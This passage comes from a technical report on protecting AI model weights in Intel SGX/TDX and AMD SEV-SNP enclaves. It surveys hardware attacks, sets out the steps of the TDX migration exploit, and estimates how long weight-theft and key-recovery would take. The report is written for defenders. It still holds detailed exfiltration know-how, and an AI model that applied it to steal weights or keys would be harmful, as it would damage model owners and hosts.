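3. They took CyberLink's key-downloading enclave out of SGX and ran it as a normal program, with a forged quote.
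4. CyberLink's server couldn't tell the difference and sent the keys.
5. They added support for the keys to the free player VLC and used it to play an unmodified disc on a Linux computer without SGX.

CyberLink had also disguised or encrypted much of its code. This made the researchers' work harder but didn't protect the keys once the server sent them out.

In the first version of their survey, van Schaik and colleagues expected CyberLink to keep accepting unpatched machines. They recommended giving different keys to small groups of customers, so CyberLink could trace a leak to one group and revoke that group's keys. Revocation would protect films released later, but it would do little for a language model, because someone who has copied the decrypted weights no longer needs a key.

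The owner of a frontier model has far fewer hosts than CyberLink has customers, and can refuse most machines. But the owner could face similar pressure to accept unpatched servers if refusing them meant taking a popular model offline.

### Do these delays apply to cloud servers?

The 52-day figure comes from product lines that include many consumer machines. A cloud company has staff to update its thousands of similar servers, so it may well be faster, but it may also delay an update that interrupts service to its customers. Public measurements of how long cloud companies take are hard to find, so an owner should ask the host how long its past updates took.

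Intel has since shortened the process for data-centre attestation. The operating system can load new microcode, close all enclaves and run an instruction called EUPDATESVN, which raises the security version number without a BIOS update. The enclaves can then restart and prove that the machine is patched.

This works only for some flaws. Intel lists 24 security advisories from February 2024 to February 2026 and the type of fix each processor needs. Four apply to the main line of Ice Lake Xeons. The operating system can load two of the fixes, while the other two require new firmware. Sixteen apply to Sapphire Rapids, and six of those require new firmware. Eight of the other ten need only an update to the trusted Intel software that runs TDX.

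An advisory for Xeon 6, Intel's newest server line in that list, shows the current order of the steps. On 12 August 2025, Intel (2025) disclosed two flaws that could let someone with control of the host gain further privileges on machines using SGX or TDX. Intel employees had found the flaws, which Intel rated high severity (7.2). Intel released microcode with the advisory, INTEL-SA-01367, but said that a TCB recovery "will be planned after public disclosure."

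Intel's table dates the start of that recovery to the same day, much sooner than after ÆPIC Leak. But only verifiers using early data benefited. The default data changed on 12 August 2026, so for a year a verifier that kept the default could still accept an unpatched Xeon 6 as up to date. The fix also required a new BIOS, so the host again depended on the server maker.

An owner can avoid this without knowing a cloud company's average patching time. The owner's server can refuse each unpatched machine from the day of disclosure if it requires the newest reference data and checks the data's number. The host then has a reason to patch quickly, although the model may be unavailable until the host does.

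### What a repair can't undo

A TCB recovery assumes that the attacker stole a key that the processor can replace. On 31 March 2026, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies claimed to have extracted a key closer to the root, the "Global Wrapping Key", from Gemini Lake, a family of inexpensive Pentium and Celeron chips. Intel (2026) explained in its notice of 8 April that this key decrypts each device's own SGX key.

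If the claim is correct, an attacker who obtained a device's own SGX key could probably calculate the keys derived from it for every security version, so newer microcode wouldn't lock the attacker out. In its notice, Intel tells manufacturers to configure their systems properly and announces that attestation for these chips will refer to an existing advisory, INTEL-SA-00609, but it does not offer replacement keys.

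Intel stressed that the researcher had physical access to machines that lacked old fixes and recommended settings. It also said the problem affects only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, and does not affect TDX. Nobody would run a frontier model on these chips, but an owner's server might accept a quote from one of them. The owner can prevent that by accepting quotes only from server models it has approved.

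Patching also does not protect secrets that have already left the enclave. If an attacker copied the weights before the repair, the copy still works. A stolen file key also still decrypts the weights, as long as the attacker kept the encrypted file.

Secrets that are still inside an enclave can be at risk too. Suppose a server passes attestation in January, receives the file key and seals it on its disk. In August, researchers publish a new attack. The host leaves the server unpatched, disconnects it from the network and uses the attack to extract the sealing key. The owner's refusal to accept unpatched machines doesn't protect the file key, because the server never has to attest again. Secret's machines sealed the consensus seed on disk to avoid repeating attestation after every restart.

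The owner can reduce this risk by forbidding the enclave to seal the file key and instead sending the key at each start, after a new check. The key and the weights will still be in memory on machines that are running when an attack becomes public. Van Schaik and colleagues advise planning for this, including how to cut off affected machines and remove data from those that already have it. An honest host can help by shutting down the enclaves and installing the fix. If the host is the attacker, the owner has no reliable way to make it delete anything.

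## Intel's withdrawal of SGX and the move to TDX

On 9 October 2026, Intel announced that it will stop building SGX into new processors. Benchmark.pl's *Intel mówi "dość”. Ta technologia przechodzi na emeryturę* (2026) reported the decision the same day. Intel will focus on TDX, which shields whole virtual machines. Anyone protecting model weights on future Intel servers will therefore probably have to use TDX, and needs to know how much of the record of attacks on SGX applies to it.

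### How Intel withdrew SGX

Intel first dropped SGX from personal computers with the 11th and 12th generations of Core processors. In *Rising to the Challenge*, Intel vice president Rao explained that the company had turned to security features designed for particular uses of PCs. He wrote that Intel was going "full steam ahead" with SGX on Xeon.

Intel introduced TDX with the Xeon generation after Ice Lake and described it as an additional choice, not a replacement for SGX, according to SecurityWeek. Intel also stated in a support note that it had no plans to deprecate SGX on the Xeon Scalable processors that had it.

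Meanwhile, Intel set 2 April 2025 as the closing date for its EPID attestation service. The alternatives it offered include its data-centre attestation.

Intel continued to include SGX in new servers. Xeon 6+, launched in 2026, has both SGX and TDX, according to Jacobs's *Intel launches Xeon 6+ Clearwater Forest with 288 E-cores on 18A node*. Under the October announcement, Diamond Rapids will be the last Xeon generation with SGX. It is due to launch in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 7 ‘Diamond Rapids’ CPUs officially launching in 2027*. Intel promises security updates for existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s.

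Intel says it is moving from SGX to TDX because TDX is easier to deploy, works better at scale and suits the way cloud companies operate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Developers have to adapt a program for SGX, while most existing software can run in a TDX virtual machine with few changes. Antipov (2026) adds in *Конец эпохи SGX* that the spread of TDX among cloud providers was one of Intel's main arguments for the move.

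Tom's Hardware notes that Intel did not cite security as a reason. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) interprets the decision as an implicit admission that AMD had made the better choice for cloud hosts. The attacks on SGX may also have influenced Intel, though nothing in its reported reasons suggests this. Moving to TDX would not have prevented the attacks on the memory bus, because TDX uses the same memory encryption.

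### How TDX protects a virtual machine

A hypervisor normally has full access to the virtual machines it runs. TDX places Intel software, called the TDX module, between them. The module runs in a special processor mode and in reserved memory that the hypervisor can't read. The hypervisor still schedules the virtual machines and supplies their memory, but it must call the module to carry out any operation on protected data. Intel calls a virtual machine protected this way a trust domain.

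*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes the main steps in creating a trust domain.

1. The hypervisor asks the module to create a trust domain and gives it a key number. The module loads an encryption key for that number into the hardware. Only the module and the trust domain can use memory encrypted with this key.
2. The module records the domain's settings. One of them, the debug setting, gives the hypervisor access to everything in the domain. Another allows the host to move the domain to a different server.
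3. The hypervisor offers pages of physical memory. The module enters them in the domain's secure page tables, which translate the virtual machine's addresses into physical ones. These tables are encrypted, and the hypervisor can change them only through the module.
4. The module copies the initial contents into the pages and adds them to a measurement, much as SGX does for an enclave. It then closes the measurement, and the domain can start.
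5. The domain requests a report containing its measurement, its settings and the version numbers of the trusted components. A quoting enclave on the same machine signs the report, which turns it into a quote.
6. The owner of the weights checks the quote and sends the file key.

The page-fault tracking that works against SGX is harder against TDX, because the guest operating system handles ordinary page faults itself and the hypervisor doesn't see them. The hypervisor can still observe some memory use, because it can detect when a domain needs a physical page that isn't present. Swidowski and colleagues acknowledge the risk from attacks that reveal access patterns but excluded those attacks from their review.

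### More software to trust

With SGX, an owner can in principle put only a small piece of code inside the enclave, such as the code that handles keys. With TDX, the protected area contains the guest operating system and all the programs running on it, as Rao told Dark Reading. A flaw in any privileged part of this software can expose the weights, even if the processor works perfectly. The guest's disk and network drivers need particular care because they handle data from a hypervisor that may be hostile.

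Moving a password vault from an enclave to a virtual machine means trusting far more code. The difference is smaller for a language model, because the software that serves the model is already large, and developers would also need to add a layer to replace the missing operating system if they ran it in an SGX enclave. An owner can reduce the code in a trust domain by removing unneeded drivers and services from the guest system.

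Attestation also becomes harder to interpret. An enclave's measurement covers one program, and the owner can compare it with a build of their own. A trust domain's launch measurement may cover only the firmware that starts the guest system. The software then records what it loads afterwards, such as the kernel and the model server, in further registers that TDX provides. The owner has to check this whole sequence. If one component fails to record the next, the owner can't use the quote to verify what is running after that point.

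Intel's trusted code has also grown. It includes the TDX module, the software that loads it, and MCHECK, which verifies that the firmware has set up the server correctly. According to Swidowski and colleagues, version 1.5 of the module added 34,862 lines of code to version 1.0, mostly to support live migration, which moves a running trust domain to another server, and partitioning, which lets a trust domain contain further virtual machines.

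TDX does offer a protected connection to a graphics processor, which SGX lacks. Intel says TDX Connect keeps data confidential as it moves between a trust domain and an accelerator that has its own protection. Xeon 6 processors support it, and NVIDIA planned to support it on its Blackwell graphics processors. In 2025, Intel expected the necessary system software to be ready later that year. Frontier models need graphics processors to run at a useful speed, so this connection is a strong practical reason to prefer TDX for them.

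### What TDX inherits from SGX

Trust domains share cores and caches with ordinary programs, so a leak from a buffer inside the processor can affect them as it affected enclaves. One of the Xeon 6 flaws Intel disclosed in August 2025 allows an out-of-bounds write in the memory subsystem under either SGX or TDX.

Xeon 6+ runs only one thread per core, which rules out attacks from a second hyperthread. But Intel plans to bring hyperthreading back with Coral Rapids, the generation after Diamond Rapids, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 6+ Computex roundtable interview transcript*. Coral Rapids should also be the first hyperthreaded generation without SGX. An owner who moves to it should find out whether a TDX quote reveals the hyperthreading setting.

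The shared memory encryption exposed TDX to TEE.fail and DDRop. Kodalapura, who leads a team of security researchers at Intel, lists protection against "simple" physical attacks, including memory probing, among TDX's objectives. Intel (2025) nevertheless classed TEE.fail, which probes memory, as out of scope. A buyer who reads only the list of objectives could easily expect TDX to protect against attacks that Intel considers out of scope.

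TDX also depends directly on SGX, because the quoting enclave in step 5 and the enclave that certifies its key are both SGX enclaves. So on current Xeons, an owner can't avoid the SGX attestation record by choosing TDX.

### What will sign TDX quotes without SGX?

A Xeon without SGX will need another way to sign quotes. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel has promised "enhanced attestation mechanisms" for TDX but has not said when they will be available. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Antipov names a replacement for the quoting enclave.

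Whatever replaces it will still have to keep a signing key secret from the host. Intel could use the TDX module, a special trust domain or, as AMD does, a separate security processor. A separate processor would keep the key off the cores where the attacker runs code, but it would not protect the key from every software attack, since researchers have extracted attestation secrets from AMD's design too.

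The existing chain will remain in use for years because Diamond Rapids has yet to go on sale. TDX customers therefore also need the SGX updates that Intel has promised into the early 2030s. If a TDX server stays in service after those updates end, its quotes could depend on an enclave that Intel no longer patches. Before signing a long contract, an owner should ask Intel or the cloud company what will happen to attestation then.

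### Intel's tests and TDXdown

Intel looked for flaws in TDX before selling it. Kodalapura describes five hackathons in which security specialists and product engineers attacked MCHECK, the TDX module, its loader, the Linux software and the platform as a whole. The teams found 76 vulnerabilities and made 12 recommendations about the architecture. Intel addressed these in the 4th generation Xeon, the first with TDX, and its successors. The number of vulnerabilities found shows that Intel searched seriously, but we can't infer from it how many the teams missed.

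While Intel was still designing TDX, Kodalapura's team tried attacks on it, including single-stepping, which had been so useful against SGX. A version of SGX-Step worked, and Intel then built a defence into the TDX module. Because the module sits between the hypervisor and the trust domains, it can protect every domain without the opt-in that AEX-Notify requires. *SEV-Step* judged this approach more principled than AEX-Notify.

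As a defence, the module checks for interruptions that come suspiciously soon after the domain starts running. If it detects them, it lets the domain execute more instructions before the hypervisor regains control.

In 2024, Wilke and colleagues defeated both parts of the defence in *TDXdown*. They evaded the detection, which relied on the processor's time stamp counter, and could again advance a trust domain one instruction at a time. The second part of the defence had its own side channel, which revealed how many instructions the domain had executed. They used these counts to attack the ECDSA signature code in the wolfSSL cryptographic library.

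A year later, *TDXploit* presented new techniques for single-stepping and cache attacks on TDX. Swidowski and colleagues cite both papers as having bypassed the defences. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) cites further attacks, including one that uses remote power measurements against both SGX and TDX.

Constant-time code for handling keys is still a good defence against these attacks, as it is in an enclave. But if researchers find another leak like ZombieLoad or Downfall on a Xeon with TDX, a weak defence against single-stepping will make the leak easier to exploit.

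### What the Google reviews found

Google sells virtual machines protected by TDX and has reviewed the technology twice with Intel. The first review, which Google Project Zero (2023) announced in April, examined version 1.0 before its release and found ten confirmed vulnerabilities. The reviewers had no access to the microcode or to low-level hardware documentation. In the full report, Google (2023) admits that some aspects of the review are "based on trust." Intel published the source code of the TDX module and its loader so that others could examine them.

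According to Intel, Microsoft researchers later spent four months examining 29 possible lines of attack on version 1.5. They too found vulnerabilities. Google then reviewed version 1.5 over five months in 2025, this time with a server for testing attacks. Valamehr (2026), in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, counts five vulnerabilities and another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements.

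Four of the five vulnerabilities could leak the TDX module's memory. In three of these, the processor reads beyond a permitted range during transient execution. Swidowski and colleagues rated them between 4.1 and 4.4 out of 10. The fifth, CVE-2025-30513, was in the live migration code. It scored 7.9 and let a hostile hypervisor take over a trust domain completely.

Cloud companies use migration to move customers off a server that needs repair. With TDX, a special trust domain on each server first checks the other server and helps exchange the keys. The TDX module on the first server then encrypts the memory and settings of the customer's trust domain, the hypervisors transfer them, and the module on the second server decrypts them.

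The attack takes advantage of a pause in this process.

1. A trust domain passes attestation with debugging off and migration allowed. It then receives the file key and decrypts the weights.
2. The host starts a migration. The module on the receiving server begins to import the domain's settings and checks that debugging is off.
3. The host floods the processor with interrupts. The module pauses the import and returns control to the hypervisor, but still classes the domain as uninitialised.
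4. During the pause, the hypervisor calls the routine that normally sets up a new domain. It asks for debugging to be on and also supplies an invalid value for a later setting.
5. The routine stores the debug setting, notices the invalid value and stops with an error. It doesn't undo the first change.
6. The hypervisor resumes the import. The module finishes without checking the debug setting again.

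The hypervisor can now read the key that protects the migrated data and decrypt the domain's entire memory, including any weights. A single machine can be both the source and the destination, and the host can leave the migration unfinished, keep the original domain running and continue to read its memory.

Swidowski and colleagues demonstrated the attack by extracting the migration key on a real machine. For the owner of the weights, this attack is worse than most of the SGX attacks because it needs only control of the host, exposes everything and requires no guessing or repeated measurements. Google's researchers, quoted by SecurityWeek, pointed out that a migration can happen at any time in a trust domain's life. A host could therefore wait until the weights had arrived.

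The flaw affects only trust domains that allow migration, and an owner can tell from the quote whether a domain does. Owners who refused such domains were never exposed, but without migration the host has to shut the model down before servicing the machine. Even after the repair, Swidowski and colleagues advise owners to check the migration policy carefully, because a carelessly written policy could let the host move a domain to a server with known flaws.

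Intel supplied corrected modules between September and December 2025 and published a high-severity advisory on 10 February 2026 (Intel, 2026). The fix adds a separate state for a domain whose import has begun, so the module no longer accepts the call in step 4. Google found no sign that anyone had used the vulnerabilities against its customers. As with the SGX fixes, owners should have their verifiers request Intel's early data.

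The second review still left important parts unexamined. It did not cover the SGX quoting enclave, the migration domain or the guest's drivers, and it could not cover MCHECK because Google did not have the source code. The worst flaw came from a new feature, and Intel is now adding more features with TDX Connect. An owner can lower the risk by turning off every feature the deployment doesn't need, as long as the quote shows which ones are off.

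### Fabricked: breaking AMD's protection at startup

AMD's SEV-SNP has protected whole virtual machines for longer than TDX has, so its record shows other ways this approach can fail. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on SEV-SNP that needs neither physical access nor any code inside the victim's virtual machine. The Tom's Hardware article *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that it works every time.

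SEV-SNP keeps a table that records who may access each page of memory. When the server starts, a separate security processor on the chip fills in this table. Its writes travel through the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. The motherboard firmware configures that network and is then supposed to lock the settings by making two calls to the security processor.

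AMD's threat model treats this firmware as untrusted because the cloud provider controls it. Yet hostile firmware could leave out the two calls. The attacker could then change the network's settings to treat the table's addresses as a device's. When the security processor tried to fill in the table, the network discarded its writes, but SEV-SNP still reported that it had started correctly.

An attacker who controlled the table could read and change the memory of any protected virtual machine. The researchers switched on debug mode in a virtual machine that had already passed attestation, and they forged attestation reports to make a malicious system look trusted. DDRop later achieved similar results on TDX, but it required adding a circuit board to the server.

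The ETH Zurich team had told AMD about the flaw in August 2025, and AMD published firmware updates for three processor generations in April 2026. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reported on 14 April that Google had already protected its servers. Customers of a large cloud company may therefore have needed to do nothing, but until the servers were protected, they had depended on a protection that the host's firmware could disable.

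*Fabricked* does not show that TDX has the same flaw. On Intel servers, MCHECK checks the platform's configuration before TDX relies on it. Swidowski and colleagues describe MCHECK as undocumented, closed and complex. Intel's teams have tested it, but outsiders can't inspect its source code as they can the TDX module's. The lack of a published attack like Fabricked on TDX is therefore only weak evidence that none is possible.

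*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another attack on AMD, which used only software to extract the secret seed behind the attestation keys of EPYC Milan, the first AMD server generation with SEV-SNP. The attackers ran their own code on the security processor's old firmware. Intel might move its attestation key off the main cores when it replaces the quoting enclave, but that would still leave firmware that has to be free of such flaws.

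### Entries for the record

| Attack and year | What the attacker extracted | Access needed | Relied on the victim's code? | Processors affected; fully patched? | Vendor's response; what stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDXdown (2024) | Access pattern: instruction counts, used to attack ECDSA signatures | Host control | Yes | Xeons with TDX; worked despite the built-in defence | *TDXploit* found new ways to single-step in 2025 |
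| TDX migration flaw, CVE-2025-30513 (2026) | All memory of a trust domain | Host control | No, but the domain had to allow migration | Xeons with TDX module 1.5; yes, at the time of the review | New TDX modules and TCB recovery; default reference data lags until February 2027 |
| Fabricked (2026) | All memory of an AMD virtual machine; forged attestation reports | Host control, including the motherboard firmware | No | Shown on AMD Zen 5; no fix existed yet | AMD firmware for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 |

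## How long it would take to leak a frontier model's weights

The attacks on SGX and TDX range from leaks of a few bytes per second to flaws that open a virtual machine's whole memory. A simple formula shows which of them could copy a large model:

time = size of the weights in bytes / (leak rate × number of machines attacked in parallel)

The number of machines matters because a busy model runs on many servers that all hold the same weights. An attacker can take a different part from each server and combine the parts.

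Many developers keep the size of their frontier models secret, but the French company Mistral has disclosed that its 2026 model, Mistral Large 4, has about 1.05 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about 1.05 terabytes, roughly all the memory that Scalable SGX can protect on a server with two processors. One machine would leak them in the following times.

| Leak rate | Time for 1.05 terabytes |
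|---|---|
| 1 kilobyte per second | About 33 years |
| 1 megabyte per second | About 12 days |
| 10 gigabytes per second | 105 seconds |

A stolen model loses much of its value once better ones appear, so a theft that takes 33 years is hardly a threat. To copy all the weights within 90 days, an attacker would need to leak a total of about 135 kilobytes per second.

### Measured leak rates

The next table converts the published rates into copying times for one machine. It leaves out incorrect bytes where the researchers reported an error rate and assumes the attack can reach all the weights.

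| Attack | Target | Correct bytes per second | Time for 1.05 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | Enclave | At most 54,000 (an estimate, not a measurement) | At least 7 months |
| ÆPIC Leak, fast setting | Enclave | 1,478 | 23 years |
| ÆPIC Leak, careful setting | Enclave | 309 | 108 years |
| CacheOut | Enclave | 3 to 25 | 1,400 to 11,000 years |
| Downfall | Enclave | 0.4 | 83,000 years |
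| ZombieLoad | Ordinary software | 5,875 | 5.7 years |
| Downfall, Tiger Lake laptop | Ordinary software | 5,870 | 5.7 years |
| CacheOut | Ordinary software | 2,918 | 11 years |
| Downfall, Cascade Lake server | Ordinary software | 2,570 | 13 years |
| Downfall, Ice Lake server | Ordinary software | 58 | 570 years |
| CacheOut, on a small neural network | Ordinary software | 36 | 930 years |

None of the enclave measurements comes from a server. The highest rates for ordinary software come from tests in which one program repeatedly loaded known data while another read it. In such a test, Moghimi could leak up to 22 neighbouring bytes at once, far more than he could reliably leak from a real victim. Downfall passed up to 70 bytes per second between ordinary programs on the Kaby Lake laptop processor he used for his enclave attack. His enclave figure of 0.4 bytes per second comes from stealing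 a single sealing key, so it probably understates how fast the attack could leak data.

The 2019 account of Foreshadow by Van Bulck and colleagues gives no leak rate, so the estimate in the table uses timings from the independent replication. To find one byte, the attacker reads 256 slots, nearly all of them uncached at about 218 cycles each. This takes about 56,000 cycles, or 19 microseconds at 3 gigahertz. With this method, one core can therefore leak at most about 54,000 bytes per second, and the other steps of the attack would lower the rate further.

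ÆPIC Leak has the highest rate measured on an enclave, but it can read only 37.5% of each 4-kilobyte page. At the fast setting, reading that part of one page takes 0.9 seconds, and copying that part of the whole model would take about 8.4 years. Pietro Borrello, who helped discover the flaw, told SecurityWeek that the attack "fully dumps its memory in less than a second." His description fits a very small enclave, but not one that holds a language model.

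These rates come from research prototypes, and better-engineered attacks could be much faster. Borrello and colleagues found that one read from the leaking part of the interrupt controller takes about 437 cycles. Each read returns up to four bytes, so at 3 gigahertz one core could collect about 27 megabytes per second if every read returned the wanted data. The prototype is thousands of times slower because it has to keep moving pages in and out and repeats its measurements hundreds of times to filter out unrelated data. An attacker probably couldn't remove all of that extra work.

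### What changes the result

The attacker has to copy the weights in the format that the enclave uses, so two-byte weights take twice as long as one-byte weights, and four-bit weights take half as long. But the attacker may not need every byte. In FP16, a common two-byte format, the first byte holds a weight's sign, its approximate size and its first two binary digits, which is enough for a rough eight-bit version of the weight. The second byte holds only finer detail. CacheOut lets attackers choose which byte positions to read, so they could skip the second byte and halve the time.

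Part of a model may also be worth stealing. A company that adapts a public model may have only a small set of additional weights to protect. At 1 kilobyte per second, 100 megabytes of weights would leak in about 28 hours. Borrello and colleagues point out that enclaves don't randomise their memory layout, so the attacker can work out in advance where to look.

A single wrong bit in an AES key makes the decrypted file useless, but a neural network can tolerate many small errors in its weights. The errors from ÆPIC Leak could be large, because the wrong values are real data from other programs and could be any number. The attacker could discard implausibly large weights, as researchers did when they used CacheOut on a small network. At the careful setting, about one byte in 13 would still be wrong or missing, and the model would probably work badly until the attacker reread the doubtful parts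 or repaired the model with further training.

The number of machines can affect the leak time most. At the fast ÆPIC rate, and ignoring the gaps in what the attack can reach, 92 machines would leak the whole model in 90 days. A thousand would take about eight days. The published rates come from tests on one core, so if a 32-core server could run the attack on every core without slowing it down, three servers could do the work of the 92 machines. A cloud company that turned against its customer could easily find that many.

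### What stops slow copying

Patches limit how long an attacker has. Intel released a fix for ÆPIC Leak 244 days after receiving the report. In that time, one machine at the fast setting would have leaked about 31 gigabytes, or 3% of the example model.

After the release, the host can avoid patching a machine that already holds the weights until the attack is finished. Foreshadow, CacheOut and ÆPIC Leak all work on an enclave that isn't running any code, so the host could freeze one replica of the model, tell the owner that it had crashed, and copy its memory over the following months. An owner should treat a replica that disappears as a possible theft. The owner can investigate every crash if crashes are rare, but a host could hide a few frozen replicas among frequent crashes.

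Keeping the weights in the enclave only briefly also helps. If the enclave decrypts them in small pieces, passes each piece to a protected graphics processor and then erases it, the enclave never contains the whole model, even if the host freezes it. To copy the whole model, the host would have to pause loading to copy each piece, and the owner would notice that the server took months to start.

### Stealing the file key

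The 32-byte key to the encrypted weights file on the host's disk is about 33 billion times smaller than the weights. At the rate of the Downfall enclave attack, leaking the weights would take 83,000 years, but leaking the key would take 80 seconds. ÆPIC Leak recovered a 16-byte AES key in 1.35 seconds on average. Van Schaik and colleagues write that on vulnerable machines, attackers can often recover an enclave's contents and attestation keys reliably within seconds.

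The host already has the encrypted file, so the remaining step is ordinary decryption, which takes under 18 minutes at one gigabyte per second. The whole theft could take less than half an hour on one machine, using the same attack that would need decades to copy the weights directly.

An attacker who recovers the key with a few errors can still find the correct one by searching. If three of the 32 bytes are wrong and he doesn't know which, he has about 82 billion keys to try. He can recognise the right one because it decrypts the start of the file into sensible data. Borrello and colleagues report that a Core i9-12900K desktop processor tests about 403 million 16-byte AES keys per second. At that speed, the search takes about three and a half minutes, or somewhat longer because AES does more work with a 32-byte key. If the attacker has also captured the round keys, he can correct far more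 errors, as in *SGAxe*.

The owner could split the file and encrypt each megabyte with its own random key. The attacker would then need about a million keys, totaling 34 megabytes. At the careful ÆPIC rate, leaking them would take about 30 hours if the attack could reach all of them. That is still much faster than leaking the weights themselves. If the software instead derives all the keys from one master key, which is more convenient, the attacker needs only the master key.

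Keeping the file off the host's disk doesn't help much either. If the owner sends the weights over an encrypted connection each time the enclave starts, the host can record the traffic and decrypt it with a key stolen from the enclave.

The owner's main protection is to withhold the key from machines with a known flaw, but that doesn't stop an attack that Intel hasn't fixed yet.

### Forging attestation to receive the weights

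An attacker with a stolen attestation key can get the owner's server to send the file key or the weights to an unprotected program. Van Bulck and colleagues point out that the attacker doesn't have to run the enclave that was supposed to receive them.

Obtaining the attestation key may be the slowest part. WireTap took about 45 minutes, while *Poster* needed to observe only one signing operation. If the owner then sends all 1.05 terabytes over a 10-gigabit connection, the transfer takes 14 minutes. An attacker with an interposer already in place could have a complete, error-free copy of the model in about an hour.

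A stolen attestation key can also do more damage than a stolen file key, which opens one version of the model. An attacker with the attestation key can obtain later versions too, until Intel revokes the key or the owner's server stops accepting it.

Patching the owner's servers doesn't block this route, because the key may come from another machine. The location checks and lists of approved processors that Chuang and colleagues describe stop an attacker who has attached an interposer to a server at home, but not a host that extracts the key from one of the approved machines.

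The owner's server can also count how often it releases a key. If a host has 100 approved machines and the server receives a request from a 101st, something is wrong. A careful attacker would instead wait for an approved machine to restart and answer in its place. If the attacker's quote carries that machine's identity, the server can't detect the substitution from the quote, so the owner has to ask why the machine restarted and whether anyone had access to it.

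### Copying all of memory at once

Battering RAM, DDRop and the TDX migration flaw give the host access to unencrypted memory without a slow measurement for each byte.

The formula still applies to these attacks, but the leak rate is now the speed at which the machine can copy data. If the attacker can read 10 gigabytes per second, copying the whole model takes 105 seconds. That speed is an assumption about the server, not a measurement from an attack, and an attacker who has to request memory in small pieces would be slower. Even at 100 megabytes per second, he would finish in under three hours. The attacker doesn't need many machines, and better filtering of errors would make no difference.

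The defences are forbidding migration, requiring cryptographic integrity against DDRop, and avoiding the Xeons that Battering RAM affects. Erasing the weights from main memory after loading them onto a graphics processor gives an attacker less time to copy them, but it doesn't prevent the theft if the host can pause the loading or copy each piece as it arrives.

### Why limits on outgoing traffic don't stop the host

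A developer can make it harder to get stolen weights out by limiting how much data leaves the servers. This works well for language models because their answers are tiny compared with their weights. Suppose a server handles 1,000 conversations at once and produces 50 tokens per second for each, at about four bytes per token, for a total of 200 kilobytes of text per second. If the limit is twice that, a thief who uses all the spare capacity needs 61 days to send out 1.05 terabytes of weights, which gives the developer time to notice the unusually high traffic.

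The limit works against a remote intruder who has broken into the server but doesn't control the network, but not against the host. Any data that ÆPIC Leak or Downfall recovers appears in a program that the host controls, on the host's own machine. The host can save the data to a disk and carry the disk out of the building. The host can also change the limit, connect another cable or falsify the traffic records that the owner receives.

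Limits written into the enclave's own code can stop an attacker who has taken over the model's software from sending the weights out through its normal connection. But they don't affect data that leaks through a processor buffer or the memory bus, because that data never passes through the code that enforces the limits.

A stolen key makes the limit less useful even when the host is honest, because an intruder can send out a 32-byte key without exceeding any practical limit. He still needs the encrypted weights, but he may be able to get them from a backup, a storage service or a recording of an earlier transfer. The owner therefore has to limit and monitor access to every encrypted copy, not just traffic from the servers that run the model.

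If an attacker forges attestation, the owner's server sends them the data. A rate limit on that server could slow the transfer of the weights, but it would also slow every legitimate enclave's startup. If the attacker already has the encrypted file, the server only has to send the 32-byte key, so the owner can prevent the theft only by refusing the request.

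## What the record predicts about future breaks

A model's weights may need to stay secret for years, so their owner has to plan for attacks that nobody has published yet. Past attacks on SGX give a rough idea of how often to expect new ones.

The table below lists 24 attacks on SGX and TDX by date, with each attack's worst result and the access it required. "Patched" marks attacks on fully patched test machines. Two of the flaws come from the survey by van Schaik and colleagues. One let the processor's built-in graphics unit read the first 8 bytes of every 64-byte cache line. The other, MMIO Stale Data, exposed sealing keys and random numbers, much as CrossTalk did.

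| Date | Attack | Worst result | Access | Relied on the victim's code? | Processors | Intel's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Page-fault tracking | Access pattern | Host control | Yes | Prototypes | Left to developers |
| 2018 | SgxPectre | Attestation key | Host control | Yes | Those without Spectre microcode | Microcode, developer kit |
| Aug 2018 | Foreshadow | Attestation key | Host control | No | Skylake, Kaby Lake | Microcode, TCB recovery |
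| May 2019 | RIDL, ZombieLoad | Chosen data | Host control | No | Skylake to Coffee Lake, some later | Microcode |
| 2019 | Graphics flaw (INTEL-SA-00219) | Chosen data | Host control | No | Skylake to Whiskey Lake | Built-in graphics off |
| Dec 2019 | Plundervolt | Chosen data | Host control | Yes | Core from Skylake on | BIOS, microcode, TCB recovery |
| Jan 2020 | CacheOut | All memory | Host control | No | Skylake to Whiskey Lake; patched | Microcode |
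| Mar 2020 | Load Value Injection | Chosen data | Host control | Yes | Nearly all in 2020 | Compiler changes |
| June 2020 | SGAxe | Attestation key | Host control | No | Core i9-9900K; patched | Same microcode as CacheOut |
| June 2020 | CrossTalk | Chosen data | User process | Certain instructions | Skylake to Comet Lake | Microcode |
| Nov 2020 | PLATYPUS | Chosen data | User process | Yes | Xeon E3 | Microcode, partial |
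| 2020 | VoltPillager | Chosen data | Physical | Yes | 7th and 9th generation Core; patched | Out of scope |
| 2022 | MMIO Stale Data | Chosen data | Host control | Certain instructions | Skylake to Rocket Lake | Microcode |
| Aug 2022 | ÆPIC Leak | Attestation key | Host control | No | Ice Lake, Alder Lake; patched | Microcode, TCB recovery |
| 2023 | PMFault | Chosen data | Host control | Yes | Xeon E3 on one make of board | None for SGX |
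| Aug 2023 | Downfall | Chosen data | Host control | No | Skylake to Tiger Lake, Ice Lake Xeon; patched | Microcode, TCB recovery |
| 2024 | TDXdown | Access pattern | Host control | Yes | Xeons with TDX | Later attacks still single-step |
| 2025 | Activation functions | Access pattern | Host control | Yes | SGX processors | Left to developers |
| Sept 2025 | Battering RAM | All memory | Physical | No | 3rd generation Xeon | Out of scope |
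| 2025 | WireTap | Attestation key | Physical | Yes | 3rd generation Xeon | Out of scope |
| Oct 2025 | AEX-NStep | Access pattern | Host control | Yes | Core i9-9900K | AEX-Notify still the best defence |
| Oct 2025 | TEE.fail | Attestation key | Physical | Yes | 4th and 5th generation Xeon, Xeon 6; patched | Out of scope |
| Feb 2026 | TDX migration flaw | All memory | Host control | No | Xeons with TDX 1.5; patched | New module, TCB recovery |
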